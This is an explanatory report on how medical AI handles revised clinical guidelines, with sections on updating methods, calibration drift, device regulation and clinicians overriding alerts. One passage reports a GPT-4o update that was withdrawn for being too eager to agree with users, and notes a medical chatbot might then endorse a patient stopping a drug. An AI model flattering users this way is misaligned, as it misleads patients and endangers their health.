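Giving models access to search has helped only a little so far. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to two research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, that can look up medical papers. In this part of the study, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on questions about current guidelines without tools. ToolUniverse raised that to 85.3%, but Biomni lowered it to 76.6%. GPT-4.1's score changed by about a point in either direction. The largest gain, 14 points, was on questions about superseded guidelines, where GPT-5 had started at only 37.7%. In one failure, the search found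 the right guideline, but other documents it returned seem to have led the model to a wrong answer. Web search raised the Gemini models' scores on newly revised advice by 4.6 points on average.

Search programs usually rank documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, and two editions of a guideline match almost equally well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". It also cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks changes to each document. In a non-medical test, VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of questions about document versions, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

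Finding the right topic is harder when the patient's disease is unknown. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the correct BMJ topic for 97.3% of treatment questions, where the disease was usually known, but for only 56.1% of questions that asked for possible diagnoses. All seven models did better with a short, relevant extract than with the full topic, which contains advice for many other kinds of patient.

Models can keep relying on superseded evidence even when the document is dated. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old evidence and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the evidence was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers changed little. When the text also stated when the evidence had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.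 Smaller models improved less.

This remedy is promising and takes little extra work for a hospital that already records when each recommendation lapsed. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher. This reduced the harm from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but incorrect dates could make the ranking favour outdated text.

Stronger instructions help less. Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old recommendation. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. Full incorporation hardly changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. This would be expected if the main problem is omission, because telling a model to ignore old advice doesn't direct it to every condition in the new advice.

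Developers can also train a model to prefer current recommendations to outdated ones. In the study that tested GPT-4o on invented outdated advice, several open models were trained this way, and the training worked best when combined with retrieval. Retrieval alone made two of the smaller models more likely to accept outdated advice.

In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of teaching Qwen3-4B current American cancer guidelines. They first asked the model whether each current recommendation was correct. If the model rejected one, they asked what it would recommend instead and how the two differed. Gemini then turned these contrasts into practice questions in four formats. In the matching format, several patients share one list of answers, so the model must distinguish between similar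 recommendations.

They tested the results by having the model work out the cancer's stage (how far it had spread) in 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry. They also ran HealthBench Professional to see whether the updates had damaged the model's other medical abilities.

| Method | Correct cancer stage | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Training on matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
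| Training on short-answer questions | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Knowledge editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Knowledge editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Knowledge editing tries to change particular facts in a model without retraining it. One such method, RECIPE, improved staging almost as much as the matching questions did, but it made the model much worse at answering ordinary questions from clinicians. Training on contrasts did not cause this decline.

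Part of the gain from training may have come from general practice in cancer medicine. The matching questions raised accuracy by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed often, but also by 6.3 points on cases whose rules had changed less. The trained model still got more than a third of the stages wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model with no special update, scored 67.3%. The study doesn't show whether large models would gain as much, or whether better staging would lead to better treatment advice.

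Huang and colleagues also show that a model can score lower on an old test after a successful update. MedGUIDE, a test published in 2025, includes questions on liver and lung cancer. Of its liver cancer answers, 92.2% still agreed with current guidelines, and training on matching questions raised the model's liver cancer score from 63.1% to 82.1%. Only 43.8% of the lung cancer answers were still current, and the model's score on those questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. A developer who relied on the lung cancer score might have discarded the better model.

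### When treatment makes a prediction look wrong

Doctors judge a prediction model partly by its calibration, which is how well its predicted risks match what happens. If 1,000 people each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 100 of them should have the event. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients well from low to high risk.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that certain untreated patients have a 10% risk of a heart attack. A new guideline then recommends a drug for everyone whose risk is above 7.5%. The drug lowers these patients' risk to 7%, so 70 in 1,000 have a heart attack instead of the predicted 100. The model now seems to overpredict, although its estimate of their risk without the drug is as accurate as before.

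A developer who mistakes this for an error may retrain the model on the treated patients. The model will then predict 7%, which is below the threshold, so the software will stop recommending the drug to similar patients.

| Period | Predicted risk | Drug recommended? | Heart attacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guideline | 10% | No | 100 |
| After the guideline | 10% | Yes | 70 |
| After retraining | 7% | No | 100 |
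| After retraining again | 10% | Yes | 70 |

Each period without the drug leads to 30 more heart attacks per 1,000 patients. This mistake doesn't affect people at much higher risk. If the drug cuts every patient's risk by 30%, someone at 20% falls to 14% and still qualifies. Patients lose treatment if their untreated risk is between 7.5% and about 10.7%. In practice the error is usually smaller because not everyone takes the drug. If half of the patients at 10% took it, the retrained model would predict 8.5% for the whole group.

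*Treatment use in prognostic model research* describes two problems in heart disease research. A model built on treated patients underestimates the risk to people who go untreated, and a sound model tested on treated patients wrongly appears to overestimate risk. Anyone who builds a new statin calculator from recent health records has to deal with this, because many of the patients already take a statin. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) gives a mathematical example in which naive updating makes a better model appear worse than a cruder one.

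In the heart attack example the mistake eventually corrects itself, because untreated patients have more heart attacks and the next version of the model reflects this. But a mistake can also reinforce itself. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient whose lungs fail after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least 10%. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. When the developer retrains the model on such cases, it predicts even lower survival for the next similar patient, who is then even less likely to get ECMO.

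Monitoring a model's accuracy would not reveal this harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can rank patients as well as before, or better, while its use makes some of them worse off. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer, then restricts it to those who a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose treatment die sooner, as predicted, so the model looks more accurate.

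They also prove that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to make them. The proof covers only a simple setting in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. If using the model had changed patients' outcomes, its old predictions would no longer match them. In the heart attack example, a perfect match after the guideline would mean that the drug wasn't working.

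### Changed definitions and other kinds of drift

When the outcome has a new definition, as with sepsis, retraining on relabelled records is the right response. Suppose that, among the same 100 hospital patients, the old criteria count 12 as having sepsis and the new ones count 9. A model trained on the old labels will overpredict sepsis by a third. Scaling its percentages down would correct the average, but it wouldn't help the model identify any of the 9 whom the old criteria missed.

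New definitions can also change a model's inputs. Huang and colleagues found that the staging rules for about 60% of their cancer cases had changed in at least three successive revisions. If a new edition moves a tumour from stage II to stage III, a model that uses the stage will predict shorter survival for the patient, even though the tumour has not changed.

Loss of calibration is common in real use. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites EuroSCORE, a well-known model for predicting deaths after heart surgery. Its predictions drifted as the patients changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* describes a model tested on an intensive care registry from Silesia, Poland, that covered 2010 to 2020. The model predicted too many deaths in the last fifth of the period but still ranked patients well by risk. The researchers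 call this level drift and conclude that a new baseline risk would correct it. Structural drift, in which the importance of individual risk factors changes, would require re-estimating the whole model.

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports a larger failure, in a model of hospital infections that resist almost all antibiotics. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, rose from 0.088 in internal tests to 0.326 on patients from 2024. A model that predicted 50% for everyone would score 0.25. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.207. The researchers suspect that the rise was partly due to changes in antibiotic policies or in the circulating bacteria, but they had only 210 training cases, so the model may never have been as good as it first appeared.

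Guidelines cause only some of this drift. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, found that calibration worsened, often by a large amount, before the ability to rank patients did. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. A hospital that monitors only the ranking could miss the decline in calibration. Blaming every decline on a new guideline could also lead it to overlook a broken data feed.

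The right correction also depends on what the model is for. In Silesia, a lower baseline would make comparisons of hospitals' death rates fairer, because they should reflect the care patients now receive. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin, however, needs to know the patient's risk without one. If the records show who took the drug and a trial has found that it cuts risk by 30%, the developer can divide the treated patients' 7% risk by 0.7 to recover the original 10%. This works only if patients took the drug as consistently as those in the trial and benefited as much. The developer should check both assumptions before releasing the new version, whatever approval the law requires.

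## Who may update a medical AI, and how?

A regulator reviews one version of a medical AI system. That version's advice goes out of date as guidelines change unless the manufacturer updates it, but software that keeps changing may no longer be what the regulator reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that continue to learn. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that the traditional approach, which assumes that a device stays as approved, doesn't suit such software.

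The main answer so far is for regulators to approve certain changes in advance. This helps only with software that the law treats as a medical device, and in the United States much of the software that applies guidelines is not treated as one.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception. The manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in the plan without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

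The current guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It recommends the same three parts as the previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which describes them as follows:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
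2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer has to keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass mark beforehand. If a change fails for reasons related to the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. For example, a retrained model and a new type of scanner might each pass a test but work badly together.

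The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and normally within its authorised indications (the conditions and patients it is meant for). The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity no worse than an agreed margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
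| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator advice | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube check on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

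The ventilator example is the most relevant to guideline revisions. The manufacturer made the change it had planned but had to apply again because it couldn't use the reference standard in its protocol. A reference standard is the method used to establish each patient's true condition, so that the manufacturer can check the model's answers. The maker of a sepsis model would probably face the same problem if its protocol specified the Sepsis-3 definition and it relabelled its records with the revised SOFA-2 scale.

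A manufacturer could try to plan for a guideline revision. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will keep its data relevant as clinical practice changes, and whether the reference standard for an update will differ from the original one. But the FDA also wants the planned changes to be specific, and nobody knows years ahead what a guideline panel will decide. A manufacturer could more easily specify a range of possible thresholds than a future definition of a disease.

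Plans are optional, and most devices don't have one. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports more than 1,247 authorised devices in total by mid-2025. The share with a plan is probably lower among all these devices, because most were authorised before the final guidance. More than half of the 28 plans were for radiology devices, which mostly interpret images and don't apply treatment thresholds. There seems to be no well-documented plan that covers a guideline revision.

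*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients outside its training data, and to do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. These are good tests for an update meant to diagnose the same disease better. But if a panel redefined the disease, a model could still pass them by matching diagnoses made under the old definition.

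Manufacturers may also want to use language models to grade the tests, as researchers already do. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for these automated judges. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a judge selects. This precaution is sensible because a judge that had learned the old guideline could approve a model that repeats it.

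### Advice software that escapes review

In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new edition on 29 January. To escape device regulation, software has to meet all four conditions:

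- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results, or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's examples of acceptable support include matching a patient's records to clinical guidelines and reminding doctors about preventive care. The agency has also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It still considers such software a device, but it won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency's examples include a calculator of future cardiovascular risk. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A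 Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA could withdraw this leniency.

The FDA doesn't review a statin calculator for doctors, so the supplier can usually change the treatment threshold on the day a new guideline appears. For the same reason, it can leave the old threshold in place for years.

Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device, because a doctor may not have time to check its reasoning. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, also lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment as a device. If the FDA applies this broadly, a program that matches patients to a statin guideline could avoid review, while one that estimates how much a particular patient would benefit could not. The distinction is defensible, since doctors can look up a guideline more easily than they can check a statistical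 model. But it also makes software that applies average results cheaper to sell than software that tailors treatment.

Language-model tools for doctors are harder to classify. A tool such as OpenEvidence may meet most of the conditions if it answers from text and cites guidelines. The difficult condition is that doctors must be able to check the basis for its advice. The FDA recommends that suppliers explain in plain language how their software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in tests. It also recommends that the output identify missing information.

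A link to a guideline lets the doctor confirm that a panel made the recommendation, but it doesn't show whether the tool missed a newer edition or an important fact about the patient. For example, checking the heart failure guidelines would not have shown that diltiazem had made the 87-year-old woman's ankles swell.

The FDA expects recommendations to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", which it defines to include clinical guidelines, without specifying that they must be current. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's review, found that the first January edition of the guidance didn't explain how chatbots for clinicians could meet the conditions. The second edition mentions AI only as one possible method behind a recommendation.

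Software intended to give patients treatment recommendations counts as a medical device. Developers of general chatbots usually state that their products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep the chatbots out of this category even though many people ask them for medical advice.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the proposed approach would assess risk by how strongly the software directs an action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. By that measure, a chatbot that summarises a guideline is less risky than one that advises a patient to stop a blood thinner. The paper also suggests that manufacturers could repeat standard tests after modifying a device, according to *When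 evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. These proposals are not in force, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance. It asks 26 questions, and the FDA (2026) accepted comments until 19 October.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets doctors check its reasoning. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that uses a patient's data to recommend treatment is normally a device, even if it only applies a guideline. Most such software needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices.

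The manufacturer has to tell the notified body about any substantial changes it plans, and the notified body decides whether they need further assessment. For some high-risk devices, any change that could affect safety or performance needs approval. EU guidance on devices approved under the older rules treats a changed algorithm as a significant change but a simple bug fix as a minor one. A new treatment threshold changes who gets a drug, so a manufacturer shouldn't assume it can release a new threshold as a routine fix.

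The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that Europe's rules on continual learning come from the AI Act, not the device regulation.

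These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The original deadline was August 2027, which *Vibe Medicine* (2026) still gives. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed adding predetermined change plans to the device regulation and removing most of the AI Act's direct duties for medical devices.

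Great Britain still bases its device rules on older EU law, which puts much advice software in the lowest risk class. Manufacturers assess products in that class themselves, so they don't need an outside body to approve an update. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, has planned to move many of these products into higher classes.

The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly issued principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021, as *From Bench to Bedside* mentions. In 2023, the three regulators added principles for predetermined change control plans. They want these plans to be limited in scope, based on evidence and risk, and transparent to users. The principles alone don't give British manufacturers the legal exception that American manufacturers have.

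In England, NHS safety standards provide another check. One standard applies to the supplier and another to the hospital or practice that installs the software. Both organisations must assess what could go wrong, involve a suitably trained clinician, and review the assessment when the software changes.

### Testing and version control in hospitals

A hospital can't assume that software that worked elsewhere will work on its own patients. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The hospital had already switched the model off in April 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused too many false alerts.

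Many hospitals don't test their AI models locally. In a 2023 survey that Nong and colleagues analysed, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

Simple rules can fail too, even if nobody edits them. In 2016, Adam Wright, Hickman and colleagues described an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to order thyroid tests for patients on long-term amiodarone, a heart drug. In 2009, staff changed the drug's internal code without changing the rule, so the alert gradually stopped appearing. Nobody noticed until 2013. A regular count of alerts would probably have revealed the problem sooner.

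To trace a failure like this, a hospital needs a record of everything that can change the advice. For a language model with retrieval, this includes the model version, the standing instructions, the search program and the edition of every guideline in the library. A record of the model version alone wouldn't explain why the advice changed after an editor replaced a document.

A hospital may also need to roll back an update by returning to an earlier version. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA lists rollback among the questions for manufacturers to consider but doesn't require it for every device. Rollback is risky after a guideline revision because the earlier version may contain superseded advice. For example, one update might install a new language model and replace the old aspirin guideline. If the new model makes dosing errors and the hospital restores the whole previous version,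 the old aspirin advice will return too. Storing guidelines separately would let the hospital restore the old model and keep the new guideline, though the old model might still reproduce the earlier advice from its training.

### When the developer replaces the model

A hospital that builds a tool on another company's language model doesn't control how long that model will be available. Developers often offer dated versions, which customers can keep using until the developer retires them. Each version keeps the behaviour that the hospital tested, including any outdated advice. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. When a developer retires a version, the hospital has to test the replacement on every task, not just on the latest guidelines.

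People who use an ordinary chatbot have less control, because the developer can change the model without any action from them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to agree with users. OpenAI later said that its standard test results had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A similar change to a medical chatbot could lead it to support a patient's unwise plan to stop a drug, and a test of guideline knowledge might not detect the problem.

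HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) adds that generative AI can give different answers to similar questions. A hospital that compares two versions therefore has to ask each version the same question several times, or it could mistake this variation for an effect of the update.

In its discussion paper, the FDA considers letting the developer of a general model give the agency a file about it. The file could support applications from companies that build devices on the model. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), it wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. The file would be most useful if it also covered changes to the model, since a device company can't test an update it doesn't know about.

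### One lowered threshold in four systems

Suppose an American panel recommends a preventive drug at a ten-year heart attack risk of 10%, then lowers that threshold to 7%. The drug and the risk equation stay the same, but a woman with a risk of 8% now qualifies for treatment.

At a hospital with its own alert rule, a committee of doctors and software staff can approve the change without applying to the FDA. Staff replace 10% with 7% and test the rule on invented patients just above and below the new threshold, including some who already take the drug or should avoid it. They can also run the rule on recent records, without showing doctors the alerts, to find out how many more alerts it will produce. One likely mistake is to miss a second copy of the threshold, perhaps in the program that invites patients to appointments. The woman would then get the new advice only if she happened to see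 a doctor.

Suppose an authorised device uses a heart scan to estimate a patient's risk and marks patients for treatment. The manufacturer has a predetermined change control plan and first checks whether it allows the threshold to be lowered. A plan that covers only retraining for better accuracy would not be enough. The manufacturer would also need a new submission if the device's indications limited it to patients with a risk of at least 10%.

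Even if the plan includes the new threshold, a badly chosen pass mark could block the update. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients followed for ten years.

| Threshold | Marked for treatment | Marked, among the 100 who had a heart attack | Marked, among the 900 who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| 7% | 390 | 72 | 318 |

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity from 60% to 72% but reduces specificity from 80% to about 65%. If the protocol required the device to keep its original specificity, as Fibresolve's did, the new version would fail even though it was applying the panel's advice correctly. A better test would check whether the device's estimates are accurate between 7% and 10%, where they had not previously affected treatment. In this example, 12 of the 150 newly marked patients (8%) had a heart attack, which is within the expected range.

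If the device has no plan, the manufacturer has to decide whether the new threshold could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It probably could, since the device would mark 150 more patients in every 1,000 for treatment. If so, the manufacturer has to test the new version and apply to the FDA. For the most common type of application, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions.

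Until then, the device will still not mark the woman for treatment. If it displays her 8% risk, her doctor can compare that with the new threshold. If it displays only "no treatment", the doctor may not realise that she now qualifies. The manufacturer can warn hospitals about the revised guideline, but it can't release the new version early.

The developer of a general chatbot can change the model without anyone's approval, and nobody requires it to add the new threshold. It might include the guideline in the training data for its next model or rely on web search to find it. Models often retain old guidance, and the developer's medical tests may not include a question about this threshold. The woman could get the old threshold one day and the new one the next, because the search returned a different page or the developer switched models. Unless the chatbot cites a dated guideline, neither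 she nor her doctor can tell from the answer which threshold is current.

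## When clinicians overrule the computer, are they right?

A doctor can override software that applies an outdated threshold or doesn't account for something important about a patient. But doctors also override good advice, and the software usually logs both kinds of override the same way. The psychologist Paul Meehl studied a similar problem in the 1950s, when the advice came from a formula on paper.

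### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl compared statistical prediction, in which a formula combines recorded facts in a fixed way, with clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts and makes a judgement. In a 1957 essay, he imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema that evening. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, anyone sensible would disregard the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are rare and nobody in its data had one.

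Meehl therefore accepted that people should sometimes override a formula, but he expected them to do it too often, because few exceptions are as clear as a broken leg. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and everybody knows that a broken leg tends to keep a person at home. Experts usually have weaker reasons for making an exception, such as an impression from an interview or a theory about someone's character. Everyone is unusual in some way, so an expert who looks for a reason to depart from the formula will usually find one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who were free to override a formula made more wrong changes than right ones.

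The case of the 87-year-old whose diltiazem made her ankles swell is close to the broken-leg example, because her doctor could check the explanation by replacing the drug. A doctor who withholds a recommended drug because of a vague feeling that it won't suit the patient has a much weaker case for overruling the computer.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl had suggested in 1996 that the clinicians' few wins were partly luck and partly due to information the formula didn't have. A doctor who has just examined a patient often has such information.

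The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in the 1940s to applying group figures to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. This is true, but ignoring the group figure improves decisions only if the expert can tell which people are the exceptions.

### How often the rule has to be wrong

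Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Overriding the rule reverses its answer, which corrects a mistake if the rule was wrong and creates one if it was right. Overrides therefore help overall only if the rule is wrong in more than half the cases where doctors override it.

The table shows a rule that is right for 80 of 100 patients and a doctor who overrides it for 20 of them.

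| Rule's mistakes among the 20 overridden cases | Right decisions for all 100 patients |
|---|---|
| 4 (the doctor picks cases at random) | 68 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 12 | 84 |
| 20 (the doctor finds every mistake) | 100 |

This rule is wrong for 20% of patients, so to improve on it, the doctor has to override it in a group where it is wrong at least half the time, or two and a half times as often as average. For a rule that is wrong for only 5%, the error rate in the overridden cases would have to be ten times the average. Better rules are therefore harder to improve on, even for a doctor who knows things the rule leaves out.

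In medicine, wrongly following a recommendation and wrongly overriding it are rarely equally harmful. If wrongly giving a drug is four times as bad as wrongly withholding it, a doctor should withhold it once the chance that the recommendation to give it is wrong exceeds 20%. When there are more than two options, an override can also replace one wrong drug with another, so it helps only if the doctor's choice is right more often than the recommendation when the two differ.

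### Dismissed medication alerts

The most studied overrides are of medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled research on interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them.

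Reviewers, often pharmacists, usually judge whether overrides were right by reading the patients' records and applying criteria they agreed on beforehand. Nanji and colleagues (2018) reviewed three years of alerts this way at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but the share depended heavily on the type of alert.

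| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98.0% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Switch to a drug on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 62.0% |
| Switch because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Switch because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

Duplicate-drug alerts are easy to dismiss correctly, because a patient may need two strengths of the same tablet. Alerts about age and kidney function more often identify a problem the doctor has missed.

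Other hospitals' results vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 14.3% to 57% for alerts about older patients and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides for drug interaction alerts ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

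The share of appropriate overrides can fall even as doctors make better use of alerts, so the low figures for older patients don't necessarily mean that doctors ignore good advice about them. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors overrode only 2.3% of alerts about older patients in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined inappropriate. An earlier study of the hospital's previous alert system found that doctors overrode 87.1% of alerts about older patients, and that 57% of those overrides were appropriate.

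The Boston researchers also found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 alerts when patients received the drug after an inappropriate override, compared with 2.7 after an appropriate one. Most of the 56 events were changes on a heart tracing, and 52 could have had a cause other than the drug. Appropriate overrides were much more common, however, and preceded about three-quarters of the events, so preventing every inappropriate override would have left most of the recorded harm.

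### Bad alerts or bad doctors?

At the same hospital in 2017 and 2018, doctors overrode all 42,195 alerts about drugs and kidney function, according to EHRIntelligence. Researchers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate, but only 12.5% of the alerts recommending a dose change. By that assessment, doctors were right to dismiss most of the alerts, but they also dismissed the ones worth considering.

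Many of the mistaken alerts in the intensive care units had simple causes:

- Of 99 allergy alerts about paracetamol, 89 came from a recorded allergy to a product that combined it with another drug, such as oxycodone.
- Of 170 alerts about sudden kidney injury, 88 appeared when the patient's kidneys were already recovering.
- The software warned about two blood thinners when the doctor was stopping one and starting the other.

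Alerts can also appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it.

The Boston hospital had spent years tailoring its own alert system. When it moved to a commercial one in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and doctors overrode some types much more often. The change in software explains the increase in overrides better than a sudden decline in the doctors' judgement would.

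Too many false alarms can still make doctors' decisions worse. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding alerts can become a habit that causes clinicians to miss the ones that matter. Removing useless alerts may therefore help more than telling doctors to pay attention. Removing all alerts would be a mistake, because *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US review of patient safety research, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software reduces medication errors, though weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

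Reviews of overrides are also limited by their criteria, which reviewers base largely on guidelines and published research. "Appropriate" therefore mostly means that the doctor had a reason the criteria allow. Doctors' most common reasons included "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated this before". Past tolerance is good evidence about the individual patient, but a doctor who promises to monitor may not do it. Outdated criteria can also make newer advice look wrong, as in tests of medical AI. Reviewers agree closely, but that mainly shows that they apply the criteria consistently.

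### When doctors depart from guidelines

Two groups of economists have studied departures from guidelines more directly. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues studied the use of blood thinners to prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation. Guidelines recommended the drugs according to CHADS2, a score that adds points for age, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and previous strokes. Many doctors did not follow these recommendations.

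If the doctors could tell which patients would benefit most, they should have departed from the guidelines in ways that directed the drugs to those patients. To test this, the researchers used randomised trial data to estimate how the benefit varied with patients' characteristics, then compared the estimates with treatment decisions in the US veterans' health system. The differences in benefit that they could measure did not justify the departures. They estimated that stricter adherence to the guidelines could prevent 24% more strokes.

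This is good evidence against the idea that doctors usually depart from guidelines for sound medical reasons, but it doesn't show that every departure was a mistake. Frequent falls or heavy drinking can make a blood thinner more dangerous, and a patient's records may not mention them. Some patients also fear a serious bleed more than a stroke, and a count of strokes prevented doesn't reflect their choice.

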